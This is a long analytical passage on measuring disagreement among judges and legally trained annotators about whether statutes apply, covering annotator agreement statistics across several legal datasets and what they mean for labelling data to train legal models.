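A reversal shows that a higher court disagreed with a lower one about the same case. In the sample of published appeals opinions, panels reversed or vacated the decision below, at least in part, in 428 of 1,025 cases (42%). That is more than five times the dissent rate. One possible reason is that appeals judges don't have to work with the trial judge.

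Many reversals are based on something other than statutory coverage, such as the evidence or a procedural mistake. Appeals courts also review only the decisions that losing parties choose to appeal, and they sometimes affirm rulings they disagree with because they must defer to trial judges on certain points. The Supreme Court reversed 23 decisions and vacated 18 in its 2022 Term, but its reversal rate depends heavily on which cases the justices agree to hear.

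Conflicts between appeals courts can be more useful because they often concern the meaning of one provision. Before the Supreme Court decided *Smith*, the Eleventh Circuit had held that trading a gun for drugs counts as "using" it, and the Ninth Circuit had taken the opposite view of a similar trade. Neither court had to follow the other. To calculate how often circuits disagree, a researcher would need to know how many statutory questions at least two of them have answered, including those on which they agree. The answers also wouldn't be fully independent, since later courts can read earlier opinions.

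### What judges' separate records can show

Many judges sit alone, so there is no second vote to compare. But if a court assigns cases at random, each judge should receive a similar mix, so a difference in how often two judges rule for claimants is evidence that they disagree. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) shows how much disagreement is consistent with those rates.

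Suppose one judge would rule for the claimant in a share *a* of cases, a second judge in a share *b*, and both in a share *g*. Only the first would favour the claimant in *a* − *g* of cases and only the second in *b* − *g*, so they disagree in *a* + *b* − 2*g*. The overlap *g* is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, so they disagree in at least |*a* − *b*| of cases. The overlap is also at least zero and at least *a* + *b* − 1, so they disagree in at most *a* + *b* or 2 − *a* − *b* of cases, whichever is smaller.

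Two judges might decide the same 100 cases, one ruling for 10 claimants and the other for 20. If the first judge's 10 are all among the second judge's 20, they disagree on 10 cases. If none are, they disagree on 30. Their rates are compatible with disagreement on anywhere from 10% to 30% of cases.

Two judges can rule for claimants at the same rate and still disagree about individual cases. If each rules for 10% of claimants, they might choose the same people, or entirely different people, in which case they would disagree in 20% of cases. If each rules for half the claimants, they could agree in every case or in none.

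Fischman uses two Supreme Court justices to show how wide these bounds can be. For the 2000 to 2009 Terms, a standard database codes 29% of Clarence Thomas's votes and 62% of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's as liberal. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%.

Fischman points out that if the parties settle the clearest disputes, the judges may have no common ranking of the cases that remain. This selection can undermine the assumption that judges share some idea of what makes a strong case and so will usually be near the lower bound.

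In the working-paper version of the article, he applies the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, the most generous granted 89% and the least generous 2%. Two randomly chosen judges would have reached different results in 28.8% to 51.7% of cases. Judges may have read the statute's requirement of a "well-founded fear of persecution" differently. They may also have disagreed about facts, because they had to decide whether to believe the applicants.

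### Using court records as labels

A court's decision is good evidence of who won in that court on that date. To learn whether the statute covered the facts, a developer has to read the opinion, because a claimant can lose for lack of evidence even when the statute applies to what she alleges.

Judges can also agree on the winner while disagreeing about what the provision means. The National Constitution Center's *In the Supreme Court, unanimous decisions aren't necessarily the easy cases* cites *Muldrow*, in which a worker challenged a job transfer as sex discrimination. All the justices sided with her, but three did not accept the majority's analysis, which required "some harm" from the transfer. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought a change in her working conditions because of her sex was enough. The label "covered" would not record this difference, which could decide a later case in which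 a transfer leaves a worker no worse off. Justices can also agree by deciding very little, and the American Bar Association describes some of the 2020 Term's unanimous rulings as too narrow to give lower courts much guidance.

Vote counts make poor soft labels when the panel is small. Suppose 70% of judges think a statute covers a case. Under the formula from Epstein and colleagues, a panel of three would be unanimous 37% of the time even if every disagreement led to a dissent. If disagreement led to a dissent only a quarter of the time, a value they use for illustration, the panel would record a unanimous vote 84% of the time. A developer who used the recorded vote share as the label would then store 0 or 1 for most panels, although the true share is 0.7.

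A dissent on coverage is therefore better evidence that a case is contested than a unanimous vote is that it's settled. Developers could use dissents and conflicts between circuits to find likely contested cases, then ask a larger group of lawyers to decide separately, on fixed facts, whether the statute applies in each one. They would also need to include some unanimous cases, since otherwise the lawyers would never see cases where judges disagreed but didn't dissent.

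## How far do legally trained annotators agree?

Research teams that build legal datasets often have two or three lawyers or law students label the same texts, then publish a score for how well their labels match. Many of these datasets contain hundreds of items, while the experiments with judges had two cases each, and developers train on labels of this kind. But most teams ask annotators to find or classify pieces of text. Only a few ask whether a provision applies to something, and even their questions differ from the question of coverage in ways that affect the results.

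### Did the court apply this article?

French courts often apply an article of the Civil Code without citing its number, so keyword searches miss those decisions. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and software can find such passages in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*. Each item pairs a short passage from a first-instance civil court with one article, and the annotator decides whether the passage applies the article's rule. Two of the authors, both trained in French civil law, independently labelled all 1,015 pairs.

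| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 425 | 83 |
| First annotator: no | 256 | 251 |

The two annotators both said yes to 425 pairs and both said no to 251, so they agreed on 676 pairs, or 66.6%. The first annotator said yes to 508 pairs (50%) and the second to 681 (67%). Two people who answered at random at those rates would agree on about 0.50 × 0.67 + 0.50 × 0.33 = 50% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.666 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.33.

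Floro and colleagues attribute the modest kappa to the second annotator's greater readiness to say yes, but that explains only about half of the 339 disputes. The second annotator said yes to 681 pairs and the first to 508, a difference that accounts for 173 disputes. If the two had differed only in strictness, the second would have said yes to every pair the first did. Instead, the second said no to 83 of those pairs, while the first said no to 256 that the second accepted. Asking the second annotator to be stricter would not have settled the other 166 disputes, because the two also disagreed about which passages were the better candidates.

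Disagreement is high partly because the team looked for difficult pairs. A retrieval model produced 40,566 candidate pairs. OpenAI's o3, instructed to answer no if in doubt, labelled 4,206 of them yes. One author then chose the 1,015 pairs from these, favouring a wide spread of articles. As a check, the same annotators labelled 100 of the pairs that o3 had rejected. The first annotator answered no for all 100, and the second for 98.

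If the rates in those two samples held across the whole pool, the annotators would differ on 33% of the pairs that o3 accepted, 2% of those it rejected, and about 5% of all the candidates. This is only an approximation because neither sample was random, but 33% would be far too high an estimate for ordinary legal passages.

### Why "applied" is not "covered"

A yes in this dataset means that the court tested the facts against the article, whether or not it found that the article covered them. Article 1219, for example, lets a party withhold its own performance if the other side's failure to perform is serious enough. In one passage whose final label is yes, a court refused to let a company rely on this rule because nobody had established that the company had been without electricity the whole time. For a developer who wants to know whether Article 1219 excused the company, the right label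 would be "not covered".

The annotators also had to report a court's reasoning even if the court had overlooked an article that should have applied, or relied on one that arguably should not have. In a reward dataset, the lawyer usually has to decide for herself whether a statute applies.

Some of the disputes come close to disagreement about what a statute covers. One passage describes the copy of a credit offer as only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from Article 1361. The second annotator said the article applied. The first said it didn't, because consumer credit has its own rules of proof in a different code, and the adjudicator agreed with the first. Both annotators had recognised the legal idea but disagreed about which body of law governed it.

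### How the adjudicator settled 339 disputes

A third author, also trained in French civil law, decided the pairs on which the first two differed and answered no to 314 of them (92.6%). In 147 of these, the passage only stated facts or reported what a party had claimed. In 61, special rules displaced the article, as in the credit case. The remaining 106 went into a residual category.

The adjudicator sided with the first annotator 73.5% of the time, largely because the adjudicator nearly always said no and the first annotator had said no in about three-quarters of the disputes. The rate therefore doesn't show that the first annotator was the better lawyer. The published figures imply that the adjudicator upheld the yes for 16 of the 256 pairs where only the second annotator had said yes, and for 9 of the 83 where only the first had.

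The final labels contain 450 yeses (44%), fewer than either of the first two annotators gave. A rule that needs no adjudicator, recording yes only when both annotators say yes, would have produced the same label for 990 of the 1,015 pairs. The adjudicator never reviewed the 425 pairs on which both had said yes. Someone stricter than both annotators might have rejected some of those, so the dataset applies a stricter standard to the disputed pairs than to the rest.

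### Where the models went wrong

Floro and colleagues then trained classifiers on the final labels. The best one combined four language models. Of the pairs it marked yes, 81% had a final label of yes, and it found 62% of all pairs labelled yes. It marked 66 pairs yes when the final label was no, and the first two annotators had disagreed on 45 (68%) of them.

The paper compares the two-thirds (68%) of false positives that came from disputed pairs with the one-third of all pairs that were disputed, which makes the concentration look stronger than it is. Only pairs whose final label is "no" can produce false positives, and 314 of those 565 pairs (56%) were disputed, so the fair comparison is between 68% and 56%. The classifier wrongly labelled 14.3% of the disputed "no" pairs as "yes", compared with 8.4% of the undisputed ones. All nine individual classifiers in the same experiment also had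 a higher false positive rate on disputed pairs, and for seven of them the difference was larger than chance would usually produce.

Besides its false positives, the classifier missed 172 pairs labelled yes, and both experts had agreed on 161 of them. Counting both kinds of error, it was wrong on 17% of the disputed pairs and 27% of the undisputed ones. The paper's title is therefore accurate for false positives but not for errors overall.

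On disputed pairs, a program that always answered no would still be right more often than the classifier, since 93% of those pairs are labeled no. The classifier's confidence was also misleading. When it gave an 80–90% chance of yes, the final label was yes for 98% of undisputed pairs but 38% of disputed ones, though there were only 24 disputed pairs in that range.

For each of the 45 false positives on disputed pairs, one of the first two annotators had also said yes, so the dataset counts the model as wrong for giving the same answer as a trained lawyer. Some of those answers may be plain mistakes and others may be defensible readings that were outvoted 2–1, but the final labels don't show which are which.

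The choice of annotator can change which model looks better. The team also tested ten language models on the question without training them on it. Against the final labels, LLaMA-3.1-8B was right 65% of the time and Gemma-2-27B 49%, but against the second annotator's labels, LLaMA was right 47% of the time and Gemma 69%. Gemma answered yes for 94% of pairs and LLaMA for 22%, so each did better against the labels that suited its tendency to answer yes or no. Both models date from 2024, but the same problem would arise with newer models if they differed as much in how often they answer yes.

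### Could this post be prosecuted?

In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three annotators read 100 hateful English-language posts about immigrants or women and decided whether each was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. This task is much closer to deciding whether a statute applies. One annotator was a doctoral candidate in criminal law, one was a master's student in criminology, and one held a master's degree in European law. Each spent about ten hours on the task, including three hours reading and summarising the laws.

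| Law | Kappa for the three pairs of annotators | Average | Posts that divided the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.12, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.19 | 48 of 100 |
| Italy | 0.31, 0.37, 0.59 | 0.42 | 33 of 100 |
| UK | 0.30, 0.39, 0.61 | 0.43 | 33 of 100 |

When three annotators split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so two annotators chosen at random differed on about 32% of the posts under Greek law and 22% under Italian or UK law. The same people annotated the same posts each time, so the gap probably comes from the laws or from how well the annotators knew them. Every pair had low agreement under Greek law, so one unusual annotator is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

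Most of the annotators' disagreements were about whether a post incited violence, which is often unclear from a short message without context. One post demanded mass deportation and used a hashtag about building a wall. Two annotators saw no clear racial motive. The third considered the date, the political climate and the reference to the US–Mexico border, and found the post prosecutable. The guidelines didn't specify whether annotators should use such background, so part of this disagreement is about the facts.

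The criminology student and the European law graduate agreed with each other more than either did with the doctoral candidate, under all three laws. A majority vote would therefore probably have overruled the doctoral candidate, who had the most training in criminal law, more often than either of the others. Instead of taking a majority vote, Korre and colleagues kept the number of yes votes and called the four possible results prosecutable, likely prosecutable, unlikely prosecutable and not prosecutable. This preserves the vote share, but the names are misleading, because a post that two out of three annotators consider prosecutable isn't necessarily one that a prosecutor is likely to pursue.

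Korre and colleagues also describe a German dataset by Zufall and colleagues. Its annotators worked through a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions, but they still agreed less about whether a post was punishable than about the parts of that legal conclusion. Kappas were 0.52 to 0.70 for the group a post targeted and the conduct it involved, and 0.33 to 0.43 for whether it was punishable.

### Does the documentation comply?

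Some newer studies cover compliance judgments, which also require applying a provision to facts. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers judged whether excerpts of technical documentation complied with articles of the EU's AI Act, with three of them reviewing each excerpt. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa but can handle more than two annotators and missing answers.

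The paper calls this level of agreement moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Leaving out some of the annotators raised alpha to 0.786. The increase alone is not evidence that the remaining annotators were right, because removing whoever disagrees most raises the score even if that person is the best lawyer in the group. A developer would need a separate reason to exclude someone, such as poor results on cases with a settled answer.

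### Which facts matter to the outcome?

In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Two specialists, a former case lawyer at the court and a former trainee there, read the facts of 40 cases. For each article that the applicant relied on, they predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the facts that supported the prediction. This gave 76 case-article pairs.

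The specialists' average kappa was 0.24, with individual pairs ranging from −0.03 to 0.56. These scores measure agreement on which words to highlight, not on whether there was a violation. Two lawyers can predict the same outcome but highlight different paragraphs, or highlight the same paragraph and draw opposite conclusions from it.

Xu and colleagues expected the specialists to agree less on cases in which the court's judges had divided, but the specialists agreed more on them. Average kappa was 0.344 for cases with a split vote and 0.218 for unanimous ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled between the judgment and the annotation. That is possible but somewhat strained, because the cases came from 2019 to 2022 and the paper appeared in 2023.

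A simpler explanation is that judges can disagree about how to weigh facts that everyone considers important. If a case depends on one police interview, both specialists will highlight the interview, and the judges may still split 4–3 over whether it was fair. The specialists said that they could select the same facts and interpret them differently. If this explanation is right, we can infer little from the result about whether lawyers agree on the outcome of cases that divide judges. The result also rests on only 40 cases, and several of the 76 pairs share the same facts, so the evidence is weaker than 76 independent comparisons would be.

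Another result is harder to interpret because the paper describes it inconsistently. The discussion reports that the specialists agreed more on highlights when they predicted different outcomes. But according to the description of the method, code 1 means that they predicted the same outcome, and agreement was higher in the cases coded 1 (0.341 against 0.225). If that description is correct, the result shows that people who expect the same outcome pick similar facts, which is unsurprising.

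Incomplete instructions lowered agreement more than difficult law did. The court's public database omitted some of the applicants' secondary complaints, and the team restored them by hand. Average kappa on those complaints was 0.086, compared with 0.278 on the rest. Kappa was also low (0.150) for Article 6, on fair trials, because the article has many parts and the specialists didn't know which one the applicant meant. A developer who asks whether "Article 6" applies, without naming the paragraph, could expect similarly low agreement.

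### Datasets that measure agreement about text

Other statutory datasets report agreement on something other than whether a statute applies. The experts who built *PROSLEX* worked only with judgments in which the court had upheld the section of the Indian Penal Code they were studying, so they already knew that it applied. Their average score of 0.79 measures how much the wording of the passages they chose overlapped, not whether they agreed that the facts amounted to rioting or cheating.

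*ANNOTARES* (2026) covers the logical structure of German statutes. Its annotators marked words in the statutes themselves, with no facts to apply them to.

For *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), eight law students marked features of 200 provisions, with two or three students on each task. Before they revised any answers, two students reached a kappa of 0.91 on references to other laws, which are easy to spot. Three students reached an alpha of 0.79, which is good agreement, on clauses that set a rule's scope. Lawyers who agree on which sentence limits a rule can still disagree about whether it covers a particular company.

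The students had also trained together for more than ten rounds, and the team kept updating the guidelines until the students' disagreements no longer came from reading the instructions differently. A developer who hires lawyers for an afternoon would probably get lower agreement scores, even on the same provisions.

### What usually happens to the disagreement

In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) reviewed how the makers of legal datasets handle disagreement. In every dataset he analysed, they had removed all traces of it from the final labels. They often wrote little in the accompanying papers about how they got from the first annotations to those labels, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the labels are.

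Braun examined 29 publications. According to *Deciphering disagreement*, average agreement was 0.76 for those that reported Cohen's kappa, 0.675 for Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two annotators) and 0.677 for Krippendorff's alpha. No alpha exceeded 0.78. A common rule of thumb treats an alpha of 0.80 as reliable and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions, so the average alpha was just above the lower threshold.

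These averages probably overstate agreement in the field. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), citing Braun, notes that many studies use a single annotator or don't report agreement, and a team with a poor score has less reason to publish it. The averages also combine many kinds of task, so they don't estimate agreement about whether a statute applies. All three are well above the kappas for the French passages and the hate-speech posts.

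When teams do describe how they settled disagreements, the methods vary a good deal:

- Floro and colleagues gave disputed pairs to a third lawyer, who was free to answer either way.
- In *Mining Legal Arguments*, a co-author with a legal background decided every disagreement, choosing from the labels that the original annotators had proposed.
- The lead author of *ANNOTARES* annotated the whole corpus and served as the expert reference. Where disputes remained, the final label followed the lead author in 12.7% of instances and the other annotator in 2.9%.
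- The *PROSLEX* team kept whichever annotation gave more detailed legal reasoning, unless the wording differed enough to need the senior expert.

Each of these methods produces a hard label that reflects a preference, either for a particular person's judgment or for longer explanations. A reward model trained on the labels could learn that preference along with the law.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

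| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floro and colleagues | Did the passage apply this article? | 2, plus an adjudicator | Cohen's kappa | 0.33 |
| Korre and colleagues, Greek law | Is the post prosecutable? | 3 | Average Cohen's kappa | 0.19 |
| Korre and colleagues, Italian law | Same question | 3 | Average Cohen's kappa | 0.42 |
| Korre and colleagues, UK law | Same question | 3 | Average Cohen's kappa | 0.43 |
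| *AIReg-Bench* | Does the documentation comply? | 3 per excerpt | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.651 |
| Xu and colleagues | Which words in the facts matter? | 2 | Average Cohen's kappa | 0.24 |
| *PROSLEX* | Which passages support a section known to apply? | 2 per section | Overlap in wording | 0.79 |
| *Deciphering disagreement* | Where does the text refer to another law? | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.91 |
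| *Deciphering disagreement* | Which text sets a rule's scope? | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.79 |

Two annotators agreed on about 67% of the French pairs and 68% of the posts under Greek hate-speech law. The kappas in the table still differ, at 0.33 for the French pairs and 0.19 for the Greek posts, because the mix of answers was different. The annotators said yes to more than half of the French pairs but called only about a quarter of the posts prosecutable.

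In the French control sample, the two annotators agreed on 98 of the 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, but their kappa is zero. The first annotator said no every time and the second did so 98% of the time, so chance alone would give 98% agreement. The same two annotators, answering the same question, have a kappa of 0.33 on difficult pairs and zero on these easy ones.

Rare categories cause the same problem in EU legislation. The law students agreed on 95% of the text they compared for prohibitions, with an alpha of 0.49. They agreed on only 80% for the consequences of if-then rules, but alpha was higher, at 0.59. A developer who looked only at alpha would conclude that prohibitions need more work, although the students disagreed about four times as often on the consequences.

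The unit of comparison also matters. A kappa of 0.3 over words in a long judgment measures something different from a kappa of 0.3 over whole cases. Annotators' training and the selection of items affect the score too, as the ten rounds of practice and the filtering by o3 show.

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing every annotator's answer to every item. Anyone can use the four counts in the French table to calculate raw agreement and kappa, and to see how much of the disagreement comes from one annotator saying yes more often. Readers can't recover those counts from kappa alone.

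## Why do competent lawyers disagree, and how much of it is error?

Counts of lawyers' answers show how often they disagree, but not why. Sometimes a lawyer makes a mistake, such as overlooking a date or ticking the wrong box. Sometimes the facts are incomplete or the instructions are unclear. Careful lawyers who have everything they need can still disagree because they require different degrees of confidence before they say yes, read statutes by different methods, or prefer different outcomes, or because the statute uses a vague word. The cause matters to a developer because correcting a mistake makes a label more accurate, while overruling a defensible reading only hides the disagreement.

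### Missing facts, unclear instructions and thresholds

The law students who labelled EU provisions for *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* saw one provision at a time. One provision let sellers use up stocks produced and labelled before 12 November 2013. It reads like an exception to a general rule, but the students couldn't check whether such a rule existed, so some labelled it an exception and others didn't. They might have agreed if they had seen the whole regulation.

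Other disputes came from the instructions. The students had to mark references to documents that "can be considered 'law'", and one included technical standards while the other didn't. An extra sentence in the guidelines would have made them agree. But whoever wrote it would have been choosing a definition of law, so the agreement wouldn't show that either student had made a mistake.

Two lawyers can also weigh a case identically and still record different answers. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that § 924(c) covers Smith's trade. One answers "covered" because that is more likely than not. The other answers "not covered" because she wants a clearer text before adding years to a prison sentence. This kind of difference in strictness accounted for about half of the disputes between the two French annotators. Developers can reduce it by stating the threshold or asking for a probability.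 But how much doubt should help a defendant is partly a legal question, so a fixed threshold can also settle a point on which lawyers really do differ.

### Words, text and purpose

In *Bryan Garner on Words*, Garner distinguishes several kinds of ambiguity, and one provision can have more than one. Lexical ambiguity concerns what a word means, as with "uses" in *Smith*. Syntactic ambiguity concerns how words fit together, as with how far "knowingly" reaches in the child pornography statute. Lawyers can disagree about either without anyone having misread the statute. Dictionaries and examples of usage help with lexical ambiguity, and grammar and parallel provisions help with syntactic ambiguity.

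Even labels for the parts of a provision can have unclear boundaries. In the EU dataset, students often disagreed about sentences such as "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework". This sentence fits both labels that students gave it: an obligation, because the state must act, and a power, because a framework lets the state impose duties on people.

Lawyers may also disagree about how much a statute's purpose should count. Text and purpose can conflict because a rule usually bans a type of act to prevent some harm, and the act and the harm don't always occur together. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) uses drink-driving as an example. Some drivers who have been drinking pose no special risk, and some sober drivers are dangerous. A judge who follows the text will sometimes punish harmless conduct, while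 one who follows the purpose must decide what is harmful, which takes longer and leaves more room for error and moral disagreement.

The first of their four studies used a restaurant instead of a park. A customer's dog had jumped, run and barked, so the restaurant's owner banned dogs to keep them from bothering other customers. Each participant read four of eight possible incidents and said whether the person had broken the rule. In one, a woman carried a dog in her purse that was so quiet it could pass for a teddy bear. In others, a customer brought a stuffed dead dog, or a live one in a realistic pig costume. Participants also rated whether the thing was a dog, whether it looked and behaved like one, and whether it bothered the other customers.

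Across the four studies, text affected people's answers more than purpose did, but the balance depended on how people were thinking. People relied more on how blameworthy the person seemed when conditions encouraged a spontaneous judgment, and that effect disappeared when conditions encouraged analysis. An annotator paid by the case might therefore read a rule differently from one with the same training and an afternoon to think.

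The evidence about lawyers is weaker because 227 of the restaurant study's 272 volunteers, who were recruited through social media, reported no legal training. Some lawyers may have learned to put text first and others purpose, so two lawyers could disagree consistently without either misapplying her own method.

It can also be hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from different methods or different preferred outcomes. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) describes a longstanding question about whether judges who cite dictionaries and rules of grammar are sincerely looking for ordinary meaning or justifying a result they already wanted.

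### Is the text ambiguous, or do I just want one side to win?

In *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (2010), Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani asked whether people who call a statute ambiguous mean that they are uncertain themselves or that readers as a group would disagree. In the second case, readers would disagree "however certain each of them may be individually", according to one version of the abstract in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010).

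According to the abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, in a survey of nearly 1,000 law students, policy preferences strongly biased the students' answers when they were asked whether a statute was ambiguous in their own minds. The bias did not appear when they were asked whether ordinary readers would read the text the same way. Farnsworth and colleagues later explained that students with strong preferences about a case were much less likely to call the statute ambiguous.

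If a developer asks only one lawyer whether a case is contested, the answer may therefore partly reflect how much the lawyer cares about the result. A lawyer who badly wants the defendant to win is more likely to find the text clear, and the developer may then record the case as settled in the dataset.

### From ambiguity to meaning

The second project, the larger survey that included *Smith*, was about what a statute means rather than whether it is ambiguous. Farnsworth and colleagues first asked each student who should win as a matter of policy, regardless of the text. They then told the students to set that preference aside and choose the better reading. Some judged the text's ordinary meaning, some the drafters' intent, and some which reading ordinary readers would choose. The team varied the order of the questions between cases and found that it made no difference.

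Students' readings followed their preferences despite the instruction. The team scored both on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 most favours the government. With the cases pooled, each one-point rise in preference went with a rise in the reading of about 0.53 points when the question was about ordinary meaning, 0.48 when it was about drafters' intent, and only 0.21 when it was about ordinary readers.

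The contrast was largest in the child pornography case. The table shows how many students chose the government's reading. The last column gives the chance that a student who strongly favoured the defendant would disagree with one who strongly favoured the government.

| Question | Strongly favoured the defendant | Strongly favoured the government | Chance that one from each group differs |
|---|---|---|---|
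| Which reading fits the ordinary meaning? | 11% | 85% | 77% |
| Which reading would ordinary readers choose? | 40% | 37% | 47% |

The two groups answered the second question almost alike, which made it much harder to predict a student's answer from her politics, but students still disagreed a lot. Two students who both strongly favoured the defendant would differ about 20% of the time when asked about ordinary meaning and 48% of the time when asked about ordinary readers. In a panel drawn equally from the two groups, the chance that any two students differ would fall only from 50% to 47%.

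In *Smith*, by contrast, students of all preferences largely agreed that ordinary readers would choose the defendant's reading, which the Supreme Court rejected. A developer who used the question about ordinary readers to reduce bias would get fairly uniform labels for *Smith*, but they would contradict the binding decision.

Farnsworth and colleagues see the question as a way to focus people on the conventional meaning of words, and they argue that a modest question answered well may be better than an ideal one answered badly. They also note that the answers are hard to check. Surveying real ordinary readers wouldn't be a reliable check, because those readers have policy preferences too.

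Asking students to predict a court's decision did not work as well. In the two cases for which the team reports figures, *Smith* and a dispute over whether "a reasonable attorney's fee" includes fees for experts, students tended to predict the result they wanted. Thinking about someone else's answer therefore does not always remove the bias. The team suggests that students project their own good sense onto judges but not onto ordinary readers. If that's right, lawyers estimating how other lawyers would vote might do the same, since they probably consider their colleagues sensible.

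### Would practising lawyers do the same?

The students' preferences probably influenced their readings, rather than the reverse, because their preferences stayed about the same whichever question came with them, while their readings changed. But most of the students were in their first semester. In earlier rounds, the team surveyed students at the start and end of their first year and found no significant difference, though a year of law school gives them far less experience than a career in law.

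Using Supreme Court votes since 1953, Farnsworth and colleagues compared how often each justice sided with the government in divided criminal cases about the Constitution and in those about statutes or other rules. The two rates had a correlation of 0.94. The team argues that no known theory of interpretation would produce such similar voting on such different texts, so policy preferences probably explain part of it. The pattern could also come from a general principle, such as a belief that courts should resolve any legal doubt against the state, rather than from a preference about the individual case.

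By contrast, the experiment by Kahan and colleagues found no clear effect of cultural values on lawyers or judges, but it measured something different. Kahan's team randomly varied the parties' identities to see whether responses changed, while Farnsworth's team asked directly who should win. A lawyer could ignore whether a defendant belongs to her cultural group and still think that five extra years in prison is too harsh for a barter. None of these studies gave practising lawyers the Farnsworth questions, so the size of the effect of such views among paid legal annotators is unknown.

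If an annotator agrees to ignore her preference but then lets it affect her reading, she has made an error by the standard of the task. She would spot a slip when checking her work, but she won't notice this error because the biased reading may seem just as convincing the second time.

### What disappears on a second look

*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* had student annotators reconsider their conflicting labels in a way that limited pressure to conform. Each student worked alone and saw where the labels conflicted, but not what the others had written or who in the group of three disagreed with whom. An arbiter, one of the paper's authors, then examined the remaining conflicts and changed labels that he thought departed from the guidelines.

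| Feature of the provision | First labels | After students' own revisions | After the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Obligation | 85% | 87% | 94% |
| Exception | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| Prohibition | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Power | 89% | 90% | 96% |
| Right | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| Average of all 14 features with three annotators | 90% | 91% | 95% |

The percentages are observed agreement. On average, the students disagreed on 10.1% of the text at first and 9.2% after their own revisions, so revising removed only about a tenth of their disagreement. The arbiter then removed almost half of the rest, leaving 4.9%. These averages are only a rough guide because they weight rare and common features equally.

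According to the published abstract, revisions can substantially reduce disagreement, and for some features they did. Alpha for prohibitions rose from 0.49 to 0.71, although prohibitions were so rare that this took a change of only two percentage points in observed agreement. But alpha for rights fell from 0.50 to 0.46 after the students' revisions.

The researchers had hoped that the arbiter would correct mistakes and leave genuine disagreement alone. When agreement became nearly perfect, they concluded that he had probably applied his own interpretation of the guidelines. The final figure of 95% therefore shows that labels become more alike when one person edits everyone's work, not that half of the remaining disputes were errors.

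The one-tenth figure may not hold for questions of coverage, which these students never answered. Their long training had also probably cleared up many misunderstandings, so lawyers new to a task might correct more of their answers when they reviewed them.

### The same annotator, twice

Another way to detect slips is to give lawyers the same case twice without telling them. If a lawyer often reverses her own answer, some of her disagreements with colleagues would probably disappear if she answered again.

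A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose two lawyers hold opposite settled views in a share *s* of cases, and each occasionally records the wrong answer by accident, at the same rate on every occasion. Let *w* be the chance that one lawyer contradicts herself on a repeated case and *b* the chance that the two lawyers differ. When their settled views match, they differ with probability *w*. When their views are opposed, they differ unless the accidents make them match, which gives 1 − *w*. So

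*b* = (1 − *s*)*w* + *s*(1 − *w*), and therefore *s* = (*b* − *w*)/(1 − 2*w*).

If two lawyers disagree on 30% of cases and each contradicts herself on 10%, then *s*, the share of cases on which they would still disagree without any slips, is 0.20/0.80 = 25%. If each instead contradicts herself on 25% of cases, *s* is only 10%, so most of their disagreement would disappear without slips.

The EU study ran this kind of test on 20 of its 200 provisions, and the results don't fit the model. On obligations, the three students matched their own earlier labels 70%, 77% and 79% of the time, though they had matched each other 85% of the time on the first pass through all 200 provisions. On if-then rules, one student had a kappa of −0.08 with her own earlier labels but 0.71 and 0.79 with those of the other two students.

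The researchers infer that the students saw several solutions as justified. They doubt that carelessness explains the result, because careless students would also have agreed poorly with one another. But the scores for agreement between students come from the first pass, and the repeated provisions came at the end of 30 to 50 hours of labelling, so the students could have been careful at first and tired later. Twenty provisions is also a small sample, especially for the rarer features.

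On rights, the students were fairly consistent with themselves, with kappas of 0.62, 1.00 and 1.00, but agreed only moderately with one another. Neither revision nor the arbiter changed their agreement much. This pattern would be expected if each student had a settled but different interpretation of a "right". However, the repeated set contained at most three rights per student, so the perfect scores are very weak evidence of consistency.

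Even a good repeat test would miss some errors. A lawyer who misunderstands a legal term will probably misunderstand it both times, and the model would classify her error as a settled view. If she remembers the case, she may also repeat her first answer to seem consistent.

### Negotiation and certainty

Some teams let annotators discuss the task with each other. Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023), in *Annotators-in-the-loop*, asked nine Italian lawyers to divide 50 judgments on unfair competition into sections, such as the facts, the reasoning and the decision. The whole group met three times to discuss and rewrite the guidelines. In an anonymous questionnaire, the lawyers reported feeling slightly more certain after the meetings, and all but one said the meetings had helped them understand the task.

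From one saved copy of their work to the next, the lawyers kept an average of about 96% of the segments they had already marked, although a few revised much more. They still disagreed with each other, and agreement averaged 0.64 for main sections and 0.48 for subsections, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random marking would produce. One lawyer would mark part of the reasoning as a decision where another saw only reasoning, even though they had discussed this distinction at length.

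No one measured agreement before the meetings, so the meetings may have helped more than these figures suggest. Still, a developer shouldn't treat rising certainty as evidence that lawyers are coming to agree, because a discussion can make each lawyer more comfortable with the answer she already had.

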